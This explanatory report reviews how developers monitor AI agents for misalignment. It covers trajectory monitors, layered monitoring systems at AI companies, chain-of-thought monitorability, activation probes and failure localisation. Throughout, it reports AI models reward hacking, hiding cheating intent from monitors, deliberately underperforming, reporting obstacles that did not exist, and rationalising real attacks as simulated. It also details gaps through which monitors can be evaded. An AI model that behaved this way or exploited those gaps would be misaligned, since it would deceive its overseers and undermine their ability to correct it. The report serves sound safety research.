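
$$s_{t,k}=\alpha\,\mathrm{sim}(z_t,c_k)+\beta\left\lVert U_k^{\top}(z_t-c_k)\right\rVert_2$$

Here $c_k$ is the centre of the pattern, and $\mathrm{sim}$ measures how closely the direction of the step's code matches that of $c_k$. $U_k$ holds the directions in which examples of the pattern usually vary, so the last term measures how much of the step's distance from the centre lies along those directions. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ balance the two terms.

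The monitor then combines these pattern scores with the step's own representation, and adds how much everything has changed since the previous step. It feeds the result, $x_t$, into a small network that carries a running memory from one step to the next. After each step, the network estimates

$$q_t=P(\text{the whole run is unsafe}\mid x_1,\dots,x_t)$$

and the monitor gives a warning if $q_t$ passes a threshold. The steps so far are called a prefix of the run. A high $q_t$ is a prediction about the whole run, so the agent may not have done anything wrong yet.

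Li and colleagues trained TRACES without step labels, on runs that carry a single label, safe or unsafe. The training pushes the final estimate towards the label. In safe runs, it also pushes every earlier estimate down. In unsafe runs, it pushes the estimates up, but only gently at first, because the early steps may contain little evidence. A further penalty applies to unsafe runs if a later estimate doesn't exceed an earlier one by a margin $m$:

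$$\max(0,\;m-\ell_{\text{late}}+\ell_{\text{early}})$$

where $\ell$ is the estimate before the network converts it to a probability. This builds in the assumption that risk grows during an unsafe run.

A cruder approach gives every prefix the label of its run. A monitor trained this way warned early in 86.9% of unsafe runs, but only 56.6% of its early warnings were right. With the gentler training, the monitor warned early in 41.4% of unsafe runs, and 75.9% of its early warnings were right.

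The table shows results on ATBench and three versions of ASSEBench, which are collections of recorded runs by tool-using agents. For TRACES, it gives the better result from two versions with different observers. The early ranking score measures how well a monitor separates unsafe runs from safe ones before the runs finish, and guessing would score 50. Early detection is the share of unsafe runs that trigger a warning before they end. AgentDoG is a competing model trained to audit agents.

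| Test set | Early ranking, TRACES | Early ranking, best rival | Early detection, TRACES | Early detection, AgentDoG (Llama version) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ATBench | 82.2 | 62.9 | 47.5% | 54.5% |
| ASSE-Safety | 80.3 | 67.3 | 39.2% | 26.8% |
| ASSE-Strict | 77.0 | 67.4 | 34.9% | 24.8% |
| ASSE-Security | 96.9 | 79.3 | 62.1% | 56.9% |

TRACES is clearly better at ranking unfinished runs, but on three of the four test sets it still warned too late, or never, in more than half of the unsafe ones. Li and colleagues point out that a monitor can get a high early detection rate just by flagging too much. An untrained Qwen3-4B model did this, flagging practically everything. Overflagging is a less convincing explanation for AgentDoG's higher early detection rate on ATBench. About half of the runs there are unsafe, so the published accuracy and recall imply false alarm rates on complete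 runs of about 9% for AgentDoG and 21% to 28% for TRACES. However, TRACES had much higher recall on complete runs, at 92% to 94% compared with 74% for AgentDoG.

In one of the paper's experiments, the researchers removed the monitor's running memory and combined independent step scores instead. Recall on ATBench fell from 91.9% to 61.6%, and early detection fell from 41.4% to 23.2%. The early warnings that remained were right 95.8% of the time, so a monitor that scores steps separately seems to find the blatant cases and miss those that build up gradually.

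Only part of what TRACES learned to detect is misalignment. The pattern most closely tied to unsafe runs was an agent continuing to extract data after its searches had returned irrelevant pages, which is often just incompetence. Of the steps that best matched this pattern, 96.7% came from unsafe runs. For the pattern closest to the overnight theft, using credentials to reach sensitive accounts, the figure was 56.7%, not much above the share of unsafe runs in the test set.

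All of these runs were synthetic recordings, so nobody has shown that a warning from TRACES would prevent harm. When the researchers used its estimates as a step-level training signal, the share of unsafe next actions fell from 22% to 18%, as judged by GPT-5.2.

### Why most flags are wrong

Misalignment is presumably much rarer in ordinary use than in a test set where half the runs are unsafe. Suppose a company's agents complete one million runs, 100 of them misaligned, and its monitor has a recall of 90% and a false alarm rate of 1%. The monitor would flag 90 misaligned runs and 9,999 harmless ones, so under 1% of the flagged runs would be misaligned. Human readers averaged 103 minutes per transcript on SHADE-Arena. At that rate, checking every flagged run would take more than 17,000 hours.

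A second monitor can read the flagged runs first. Suppose it also has a recall of 90%. Its value then depends mostly on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first monitor:

| Arrangement | Misaligned runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged | Share of flags that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One monitor | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Second monitor, with independent errors and a 1% false alarm rate | 81 | 100 | 45% |
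| Second monitor that repeats a fifth of the first one's false alarms | 81 | 2,000 | 3.9% |

If the two monitors' errors are independent, people have 181 runs to check, which takes about 310 hours. But two models that read the same transcript may well flag the same harmless oddities. Giving the second monitor different evidence, such as network logs, makes its errors more independent.

The second monitor can't recover a run that the first one missed, so it makes sense to set the first to flag even mildly suspicious runs. If the first monitor had 99% recall and a 5% false alarm rate, an independent second monitor would flag 89 misaligned runs and about 500 harmless ones. This would catch eight more misaligned runs, but the second monitor would have to read about 50,000 runs instead of 10,000. To keep this affordable, the first monitor needs to be very cheap to run, and the expensive one should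 read only a small part of the traffic.

### OpenAI's layers

OpenAI uses this kind of monitoring internally. In March, its monitor for internal coding agents reviewed sessions after they ended and sent suspicious ones to people, according to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026). The company expanded its monitoring considerably after the Hugging Face incident and described the result on 29 October in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026).

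Layer 0 takes the least compute. It consists of activation probes, which are small classifiers that check the agent's internal activity for worrying patterns. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that OpenAI tunes them to catch as much as possible, even if that means more false alarms. A random 5% of the traffic that the probes don't flag also goes on to the next layer. Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), a Spanish-language news report, explains that OpenAI does this because it is still checking whether the probes can detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment.

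OpenAI can also use the sample to estimate the probes' recall, since each misaligned run found in it represents about 20 that the probes missed. The estimate will be rough for rare failures. If the probes missed ten misaligned runs, there is a 40% chance that the sample includes at least one of them. Reinforcement learning runs for the most advanced models and internal Codex traffic skip the probes and go straight to the next layer.

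Layer 1 is an AI reviewer that reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. It looks for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate evaluations. For traffic that skips the probes, it runs at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to free up space. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes.

METR and Redwood Research tested the version of the monitor that OpenAI used until 21 July. Diario TI reports that this version ran only when an agent handed control back to the user, so an agent that kept working could put off review indefinitely. The monitor also did not cover the points when agents summarised their work, which may have left about 10% of the relevant Codex traffic unreviewed between May and July. OpenAI says it has fixed most of the problems the testers found.

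The reviewer sees the context the agent had when it acted. This is fair to the agent, but in a long run that context presumably includes the agent's own summary of its earlier steps. If the overnight agent's summary left out where the password came from, the reviewer might not know either. In effect, the reviewer judges the record in parts and relies on the agent's summaries to connect them. Misbehaviour spread over many hours would have to look suspicious in at least one part to be reviewed further.

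When the reviewer flags something, an investigating agent in Layer 2 looks more closely. It can read the transcripts from all of the monitored agent's context windows (the stretches of text that agent had in view at different times), check what an evaluation was for, reconstruct the sequence of events, and run code in an isolated environment. The investigator can go back to the original steps, which avoids the main weakness of summaries. OpenAI uses one investigator for security, which looks for incidents that need intervention, and another for alignment, which looks for behaviour worth studying even if it poses no immediate danger.

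For sensitive work, including internal Codex use, evaluations and reinforcement learning, Layer 3 compares the transcript with outside evidence, such as network logs and records of past incidents. In the overnight case, a database log would show the copied records even if the agent left them out of its report. The security investigator then decides whether to alert a person. For other work, the Layer 2 investigator can alert a person directly.

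The most urgent alerts typically reach OpenAI's security and training teams within 15 minutes, and some critical alerts can pause the work automatically. Because of false alarms, OpenAI doesn't keep these alerts on around the clock for everything. According to Diario TI, only training of the most advanced models can page someone at any hour. Most other alerts go out only during working hours, and alerts for internal Codex traffic are switched off. If an OpenAI employee left Codex to do the overnight job, the system would review the run but wouldn't page anyone. OpenAI is working on a safeguard that would pause an agent if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes.

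How much OpenAI monitors depends on how capable the model is. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that OpenAI monitors all internal Codex traffic, every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, and most work by models it considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by 18 November the company monitored its most advanced models in all internal deployments that use tools and in most other settings.

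Customers get a reduced version of the monitor. It can pause a conversation and alert a business customer's own security team, but it doesn't routinely pass cases to OpenAI's staff. It also has less data to analyze when OpenAI has promised a customer not to retain data, and it doesn't cover Chat Completions, one of OpenAI's older developer interfaces.

It is hard to tell how well the layers work because OpenAI's October account gave no detection rates, though it included an encouraging replay of the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI did report that monitors based on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more cases than those based on two sibling models, Terra and Luna, partly because it had optimised a prompt for Sol. The system has also missed some subtle behaviour. OpenAI researchers quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* noticed that, during safety research,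 GPT-6 Astra abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that didn't exist. The monitors failed to flag most of these sessions as misalignment.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Diario TI (2026) also compared what the three companies had disclosed by 30 October:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coverage | All training runs, evaluations and tool use of its strongest models | Most high-risk internal use, by its own account, with no percentage given; a 0.2% sample of some traffic | About one million coding tasks, in a prototype |
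| Delay | Minutes for urgent alerts, when they are switched on | Review after the run, with human review days later | Not stated; the prototype did not make agents wait for its verdict |
| Live intervention | Can pause some work | None by the internal monitor, which reads finished transcripts | A live monitor for its Gemini Spark agent |

Sampling 0.2% of traffic gives very little protection against rare failures. If 100 runs in that traffic were misaligned, the monitor would have an 82% chance of reading none of them. Anthropic's incidents during cybersecurity evaluations occurred in traffic sampled at this rate. The company's monitors are also weaker than the models they check. This saves money but may reduce recall, judging by OpenAI's comparison of Sol with its sibling models.

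METR has examined Anthropic's monitoring twice. In March, David Rein of METR found that an error kept the system from reviewing calls to subagents, the helper agents that a main agent starts. Anthropic fixed the error within a day. In October, METR reviewed the company's August risk report and agreed that the risk from misalignment was low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than the safeguards.

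Google DeepMind's plan, published in June, treats agents as potential insider threats, like employees who could turn disloyal. It proposes measuring a monitoring system by its coverage, ability to detect problems and response time. Diario TI found no published outside review of DeepMind's system.

DeepMind reports that most of the events its prototype flagged came from misunderstandings or excessive zeal, not hostile intent. Some of them could still count as misalignment, because the narrow definition doesn't require a motive. A monitor that looked only for hostile intent could fail to flag the overnight agent.

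## Reading the model's reasoning and its internal states

An agent's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts, can reveal a plan before the agent carries it out. The overnight agent used the stolen password at step 412. If it had written at step 371 that it would pass the last test by any means, a monitor reading its reasoning could have raised an alarm 41 steps earlier. Reasoning can also distinguish actions that look identical from outside, such as opening a settings file to find a server address or to find a password.

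### What the reasoning adds

The best-known early evidence comes from OpenAI's *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (March 2025). Baker, Huizinga and colleagues studied a model that was being trained on programming tasks and earned rewards for making tests pass. It had found two shortcuts that worked on many of the tasks. One ended the program before all the tests had run, and the other made the testing software skip tests. GPT-4o, a weaker model used to look for these shortcuts, caught 60% of cases when it saw only the agent's actions and 95% when it could also read the agent's reasoning.

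They then made the monitor's verdict part of the reward, so the agent lost reward for reasoning that revealed intent to cheat. A little of this training made the agent more capable and better aligned. With too much, the agent still cheated at a significant rate but hid its intent, and the monitor could no longer detect the cheating.

Credit assignment explains why penalizing an agent for mentioning cheating in its reasoning can teach it to hide the cheating. Suppose an agent cheats in the same way in two runs, but says so in its reasoning in only one of them and loses that run's reward to the penalty. That run gets a negative advantage, while the other gets a positive one. The runs differ only in what the agent wrote, so training reinforces leaving the cheating out of the reasoning.

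These models are long out of date, and both shortcuts were easy to recognise once a monitor knew about them. Researchers still needed a way to measure whether reasoning stays this informative in stronger models.

### Measuring monitorability

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced a set of tests for monitorability. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, defines this as how accurately a monitor can predict a chosen property of an agent's actions, such as whether the agent is cheating. It depends on the monitor as well as the agent, because honest reasoning in French is useless to a monitor that can't read French. The reasoning doesn't have to be a faithful account of everything that happened inside the model, as long as it gives the monitor enough information to make the prediction.

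Their score combines the two error rates:

$$\text{g-mean}^2=\text{recall}\times(1-\text{false alarm rate})$$

A monitor that flags everything scores 0, and one that guesses at random scores 0.25. The score doesn't depend on how rare the behaviour is, so the researchers can compare models that misbehave at different rates. For the same reason, a high score doesn't mean that most flags are right. The single monitor in the earlier example of a million runs would score 0.89, even though almost all its flags were wrong.

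To test a monitor, researchers need to know what really happened in each run. Guan and colleagues arranged this in three ways:

- They changed one thing in the prompt and measured whether the agent's behaviour changed. In one test, the model answers cybersecurity questions after reading that it won't be deployed if it turns out to have advanced knowledge. If its scores fall, the warning caused the fall, and the monitor should find signs of this in the reasoning. One model wrote, "So choose C to be wrong."
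- They used mathematics and physics problems with only a few valid solutions. If the answer is right, the monitor should be able to find one of those solutions in the reasoning.
- They set tasks whose outcome reveals the agent's conduct. If all the tests pass on an impossible coding task, the agent must have tampered with something.

The monitor, GPT-5 Thinking, did much better with only the reasoning than with only the actions and final answers, and it generally did best when it had access to everything. Monitorability was generally low when models reasoned briefly and usually improved with longer reasoning. A developer can therefore get similar ability and better monitorability by replacing a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons at length, though this costs more to run.

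Guan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning didn't materially reduce monitorability, even in the largest training runs they examined. This is consistent with the March 2025 result, because that result came from penalising the reasoning itself. When Guan and colleagues deliberately put similar pressure on the reasoning, their tests detected the damage.

OpenAI has since released much of the test suite, so other developers can measure their own models the same way. It has also added results for models from o3 to GPT-5.4 to their system cards. METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) suggests using such measurements to decide how much monitoring a powerful agent needs.

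### Three conditions, and GPT-6 Astra

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, call monitoring an agent's written reasoning a "new and fragile opportunity". The method works only if the agent has to write out its reasoning to do the task, the monitor can understand that reasoning, and training doesn't reward the agent for writing something misleading.

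A model can do only a limited amount of computation for each word it produces. To solve a problem with many dependent steps, it usually has to write down intermediate results and read them back. An agent may therefore have to write out its plan for an elaborate break-in, but it needs very little computation to leave something out of a report. The overnight agent might reason openly about where to find a password, then leave the search out of the morning message without ever having written that it would.

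Guan and colleagues list several developments that could undermine monitoring of a model's written reasoning. Penalties for long reasoning can compress it, larger models may rely on it less, and new designs may not write it out. Developers may also accidentally apply training pressure to the reasoning.

Monitorability can fall from one model to the next. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, reports that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to write incriminating information in its reasoning. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card, which calls the decrease "substantial" and finds lower monitorability at most output lengths. A tendency to write less therefore probably doesn't fully explain the decrease.

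Astra is also better at controlling what it writes while reasoning. An earlier OpenAI article, *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, treated the lack of this control as reassuring, since a model that can't control its written reasoning will find it hard to keep a plan out of it. Forkast, a news site, reports that OpenAI's measure of this control rose from 16.1% for Sol to 60.9% for Astra. It also reports that Astra uses "recurrent depth", a design that lets a model repeat part of its internal computation before it writes the next word. OpenAI's safety overview doesn't mention this design. If Forkast is right, Astra can do more of its thinking without writing it down, which directly weakens the first condition.

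When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform in evaluations, and sometimes commit certain kinds of sabotage, without being detected. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides coded messages in innocent-looking reasoning, so it thinks evasion may mostly be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. It also stresses that these results come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol.

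In a simulation using more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags as Sol for more serious misalignment. If the monitor relied on the models' reasoning, some of the decrease may come from Astra's reasoning revealing less. For example, if each model misbehaved in 100 runs and the monitor caught 90 of Sol's but only 45 of Astra's, Astra would receive half as many flags without behaving any better. This example is extreme, but any drop in the share of misbehavior the monitor catches would make Astra look better than it is.

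### Anthropic's accidental exposure

The condition about training can fail by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic exposed the chain of thought to the training signal in about 8% of episodes while training Claude Mythos Preview. The scores for those episodes could therefore depend on the model's written reasoning as well as its actions. Redwood Research counts this as at least the second independent incident of this kind at Anthropic.

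In its risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic acknowledges errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It doesn't believe these errors create significant safety risks in a model this capable, but says the same standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable ones. Redwood Research agrees that such failures would be more dangerous in stronger systems but disagrees about Mythos Preview. It says the exposure has already made it significantly less confident that the model's reasoning would reveal an intention to misbehave.

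The effect depends on what the scorer did with the reasoning, so the 8% figure alone can't settle this. A program that only checked whether tests passed would have ignored the reasoning. A model that graded the whole transcript would probably have scored an open admission of cheating lower. In a training run of a million episodes, 8% is 80,000. If 1% of those contained an admission that the scorer punished, training would have discouraged such admissions 800 times. In the March 2025 experiments, strong pressure was harmful but mild pressure could be harmless, and the results don't give a threshold for other models and scorers.

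Some evidence suggests that Mythos Preview's written reasoning was incomplete. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes a training episode in which the model considered internally how to hide its actions from a grader but didn't write this in its reasoning. The episode can't show that exposing the model's reasoning to grading pressure caused the omission, since a model might leave such thoughts out anyway. A better test would compare Mythos Preview with a copy trained without that exposure, using a suite such as OpenAI's. The issue has persisted, and thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists the exposure of reasoning to grading pressure "quite a lot" among the topics in Anthropic's August 2026 report.

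### When the reasoning persuades the monitor

Readable reasoning can still mislead a monitor if the agent misdescribes its situation. In September 2026, Anthropic ran one of its monitors on transcripts from a real incident in which Claude Mythos 5 attacked outside systems during a cybersecurity exercise. The monitor prompts Claude Opus 4.8 to review finished transcripts, then applies a second-stage filter. It flagged about 1% of the actions when it could see the reasoning, and about 50% when Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the instructions, tool calls and results.

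Anthropic says Mythos 5 kept writing that its environment was simulated, and that this convinced the monitor the activity was permitted. The record supports the first part of this explanation well. In its reasoning, the model described 72% of the tool results as part of a simulation and clearly recognised only about 1% as signs of the real internet. But when separate copies of Mythos 5 saw each result in isolation, they judged 79% to be from real systems. The monitor could therefore read evidence that the systems were real, but it could also read the model's reasoning, which interpreted that evidence as part of a simulation.

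A second incident fits the explanation. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in its reasoning that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. The same monitor, with access to the reasoning, flagged about half of the model's actions during the attack. Mythos 5's rationalisation also recurred. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that the UK's AI Security Institute found the model often treated real targets as simulated in another incident.

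But removing all the reasoning is a crude test, because it removes more than the claims about a simulation. Anthropic also doesn't report how often the monitor flags harmless hacking exercises without the reasoning. If it flags 50% of actions in those too, the higher rate on the Mythos 5 record mostly shows that the monitor tends to flag any hacking. Researchers could check this by running both versions of the monitor on permitted exercises. They could also delete only the sentences about a simulation, or insert such sentences into the Opus 4.7 record to see whether the flags disappear.

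METR's October review can't confirm or refute the explanation by experiment. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their work relatively lightweight, and they based it solely on Anthropic's internal August report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions. A separate agreement with METR provides for an independent investigation of the incidents, with access to transcripts and employees for an initial eight weeks, which would allow a proper test of the explanation.

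The third incident that Anthropic examined shows the risk of simply hiding the reasoning from monitors. An internal research model broke into an outside system, then realised that its target was real and wrote about the harm it had caused. The monitor flagged this run, but probably would have missed it without that admission, because the actions and results alone didn't make the harm clear. Since the reasoning misled the monitor in another case, a developer could run the monitor both with and without the reasoning and investigate if either version raises an alarm. This would catch more misaligned runs, but would also produce more false alarms and cost more.

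A monitor would be safer still if it didn't treat an agent's stated beliefs as a guide to what it will do. Anthropic replayed the Mythos 5 run from just before the model committed to its attack plan, and added evidence that the internet connection was real. The share of replays in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, yet it still took actions outside the exercise about 45% of the time, so a monitor that only checked whether the model had noticed the danger would have predicted its behaviour badly. Explicitly telling the model that it had reached a live host did stop it from using its original route.

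Guan and colleagues found that a monitor often improves if it can also read an agent's reasoning in response to follow-up questions. But the answers can be unreliable. When Anthropic paused the Mythos 5 run and asked the model whether it was causing real-world harm, it acknowledged this possibility 13% of the time. The figure rose to 27% when the question described the answer as a private note that the operators wouldn't read. Mythos 5 also contradicted itself under further questioning, so at least some of its answers can't have been honest reports of what it believed.

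### Probes and other ways to read internal activity

If an agent's account of itself is unreliable, a monitor can look at the computation that produced it. As a model processes text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, which change from one layer of the model to the next. An activation probe, like those in the first layer of OpenAI's monitoring system, is a classifier trained on these numbers. To build one, researchers run the model on examples they have already labelled, such as honest and deceptive answers, and record the activations. They then train the probe to tell the two groups apart. A simple probe computes

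$$p=\sigma(w\cdot h+b)$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations, $w$ and $b$ are the weights and offset the probe learns, and $\sigma$ converts the result into a score between 0 and 1. The model doesn't change.

Probes need little extra computation because the agent already computes its activations. If each token has 10,000 activations, a probe needs about 20,000 operations per token. A separate monitor with 100 billion parameters would need about 200 billion operations to read the same token. This makes it practical to check all of an agent's work with probes. But the operator needs access to the agent's activations, which a company using someone else's model usually doesn't have.

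Probes have done well on some controlled tests. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues trained probes on simple examples of honesty and deception from an open model, Llama-3.3-70B, then tested them on more realistic cases, including one in which the model hides insider trading. The probes reached AUCs between 0.96 and 0.999. With the threshold set to flag 1% of unrelated chat responses, they caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses. The researchers still considered this performance insufficient for a robust defence.

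A probe that passes these tests may still miss an unfamiliar kind of misalignment. It learns whatever distinguishes the two groups of examples, which may be narrower than the concept its designers intended. A deception probe might respond to a lie in the overnight agent's final report, but not when the agent decided that using a colleague's password was acceptable. It might also have missed Mythos 5's misleading behavior. Anthropic found no evidence in the model's reasoning that it was explicitly aware of misleading anyone, and a model that has convinced itself of something false may have different internal states from one that is lying.

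Sampling the traffic that probes don't flag, as OpenAI does, can reveal misalignment the probes missed, but only if the next monitor detects it. If that monitor reads the model's reasoning and is misled by a false justification, the probes' recall will look better than it is.

Probes can also respond to something other than misalignment. Anthropic ran probe classifiers on the records of its three incidents. It had built these classifiers to stop people from using Claude for cyberattacks. Each one flagged more than 40% of the turns in every record, even without the instructions as input. In ordinary use, a single flagged turn would have ended the session. However, many of the flags came before the models reached the public internet, while they were doing hacking that was part of the exercise. The probes detected hacking, as intended, but couldn't show where permitted hacking became misalignment.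 Anthropic doesn't use these classifiers in cybersecurity evaluations because they flag too much.

Other methods don't require researchers to decide beforehand what to look for. Anthropic analyzed the incident records with a natural language autoencoder, which translates activations into a paragraph of ordinary English. A second tool, the template lens, measures how closely a set of activations resembles those that typically precede a particular word. In the Mythos 5 record, the results weakly suggested that the model sometimes wrote as if it were more confident that it was in a simulation than its internal state supported.

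The autoencoder can produce false explanations, and the lens scores only single words, so Anthropic looks for cases where both point to similar concepts. Even then, it trusts the written reasoning and the answers to follow-up questions more, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. However, Mythos 5's biased account affected those two sources most directly.

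## Finding the step or the training stage at which a failure began

A monitor can correctly detect that a run went wrong but misidentify the step where the failure began. Suppose a monitor flags the overnight run at step 600 because the agent's closing message leaves out how it got its test data. If the developer restarted the agent just before step 600, she would get a more honest message, but the copy of the customer records would still exist. To contain the damage, she needs to know that the agent used the password at step 412. To prevent a repeat, she may also need to know that its reasoning first went wrong at step 371.

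### What makes a step decisive

Most research on localisation looks for the decisive step, the earliest one whose correction would have prevented the failure. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define it formally. Let $Z(\tau)$ be 1 if the trajectory $\tau$ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let $\tau^{(t)}$ be the trajectory that results when a correct action replaces a mistaken one at step $t$. The decisive step is then

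$$t^*=\min\{t:\ Z(\tau)=1\ \text{ and }\ Z(\tau^{(t)})=0\}$$

This definition only partly settles which step caused a failure. To construct $\tau^{(t)}$, Zhang and colleagues keep the steps before $t$ but adjust the later ones "to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this makes the first mistake decisive in any run that could have succeeded, however trivial the mistake, because everything after it then goes right. Someone also has to judge which actions were mistakes. In practice, people choose the labels by deciding which mistake caused the failure.

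### Naming the agent and naming the step

Zhang and colleagues' data set, Who&When, contains 184 records of teams of agents failing to answer questions that required tools such as a web browser. An algorithm assembled the teams in 126 of the records, which last at most ten steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a team designed by hand, and last up to 130 steps. Three experts spent 84 hours in total labelling the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive step, and were initially unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels.

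The researchers then had GPT-4o try to identify the same agents and steps using three methods. It read the whole record at once, read one step at a time and stopped at the first apparent mistake, or repeatedly chose which half of the remaining record contained the mistake. The table averages the results over both kinds of team, with and without access to the right answer.

| Method | Named the right agent | Named the right step |
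| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole record at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| One step at a time | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Random guessing | 20.6% | 11.6% |

The method that was best at identifying the agent responsible for a failure was worse than guessing at identifying the step. Steps are harder to identify partly because a run has more steps than agents. A model can also name the right agent by luck if it points to a later symptom in the same agent's work. In the longest records, those of 93 steps or more, all three methods almost never found the right step. Counting any answer within five steps of the right one as correct raised the score of the method that reads the whole record to 43% on the Magentic-One runs, but a window that wide covers most of the shortest runs.

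### How far the gap has closed

Newer models do much better on short runs, but even the best miss the labelled step about half the time. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven language models on the 126 shorter records, which have ten steps or fewer. GPT-5.5 did best, naming the labelled step 45.2% of the time, compared with 11.9% for guessing. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, which the researchers ran separately, scored between 45.2% and 50.0%.

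Longer runs are harder partly because a mistake often looks less suspicious than its consequences. One wrong click can take an agent to an irrelevant web page, and its failed attempts to recover then attract the blame. Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, call this "downstream contamination". Their method, SOAP, uses a small language model's internal representations to give each step $s_i$ a score $S(s_i)$ for how far it departs from patterns common in other failed runs. It then passes some of the suspicion backwards:

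$$\tilde S(s_i)=S(s_i)+\gamma B_i$$

$B_i$ is the average score of the later steps, weighted by the model's attention to step $i$ while reading them, and $\gamma$ sets how much $B_i$ counts. With Qwen3.5-9B as the reader, SOAP identified the labelled step in 47.6% of the shorter Who&When runs and 34.5% of the Magentic-One runs. The best competing method using the same reader scored 21.8% on the Magentic-One runs. These are large improvements over 2025 results, but the Magentic-One figure comes from only about 29 test runs. On another collection of Magentic-One failures, SOAP scored 23.2%.

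TRAIL, another benchmark, tests whether models can find and classify the errors in a record. Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *TRAIL* with 148 records annotated by people. The best model in that paper, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11%. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) explains that TRAIL measures whether a model finds an error's location, its category, or both. TRAIL scores are therefore not comparable with Who&When scores.

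Researchers can avoid disputed labels by causing the failures themselves. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a collection of 12,326 failed runs. Its makers planted errors in successful runs and kept only the runs that then failed, so they know which step caused each failure. But planted errors may not resemble natural ones. For example, *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026) picks a step at random and instructs the agent to make a particular kind of mistake there.

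A method can also score well because of where the labels fall. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) reports that in simulated customer-service runs, a rule that always names the last step is right 67% to 96% of the time. Most of those failures are omissions, in which the agent gives up, and by convention the label marks the point where it gave up. Naagarajan and Streif found an irreversible step, after which the correct actions could no longer produce the required result, in only 66 of 596 failures. On those 66, the last-step rule did little better than chance.

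They recommend subtracting the best such rule's score from every method's score. After this correction, the methods they tested did no better than the rule on failures where the agent gave up, although several published systems still clearly outperformed it on other data.

### Most labels mark errors

Most of these benchmarks label errors rather than misalignment. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026), for instance, labels steps where an agent mishandles an error message from a tool. Who&When includes only runs that failed at their task, so it would exclude the overnight run, which passed its tests. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) is an exception because it also covers unsafe actions and refusals.

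The scores therefore support the claim about supervision only indirectly. They show that models struggle to find where a failure began even when they know there was one and no agent has tried to hide it. Misalignment may be easier to locate when it breaks an explicit rule, since using a colleague's password stands out more than misreading a file. It may be harder to locate when the agent misdescribes the situation in its reasoning, as Claude Mythos 5 did.

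### Restarting the run after each step

Resampling replaces opinions about a record with an experiment. As when estimating step rewards, a developer lets the agent continue many times from a given step, this time counting how often it fails. Repeating this for every step might give these invented results:

| Restarted after step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Continuations that fail | 2% | 3% | 4% | 61% | 70% |

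The failure rate jumps by 57 points once the run includes step 4, so step 4 is decisive. The rate is highest after step 5, but that step adds only nine points. When the agent restarts after step 3, it usually takes a different fourth step and avoids the failure, which is good evidence that changing step 4 would have prevented it. With 100 continuations from each point, the standard error of each rate is at most five percentage points, so the jump at step 4 is too large to be noise, though the rise at step 5 could be.

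"Failure" can mean misalignment here, such as copying customer records. Anthropic used resampling at a single point when it replayed the Mythos 5 attack from just before the model committed to its plan. But resampling can't trace a habit to a step within a run. If the agent copies the records in 90% of runs restarted from the beginning, no later step can raise that rate much, and the cause lies in the task or the agent's training.

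Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, applied resampling to two open Qwen models fixing bugs in real software. They looked for drops in the success rate rather than rises in the failure rate. The method requires tasks that the agent sometimes solves, and for the larger model, only 21 of 150 tasks qualified. The researchers analysed 47 failed runs by that model and 60 by the smaller one, all of which were failures to fix a bug, not misalignment.

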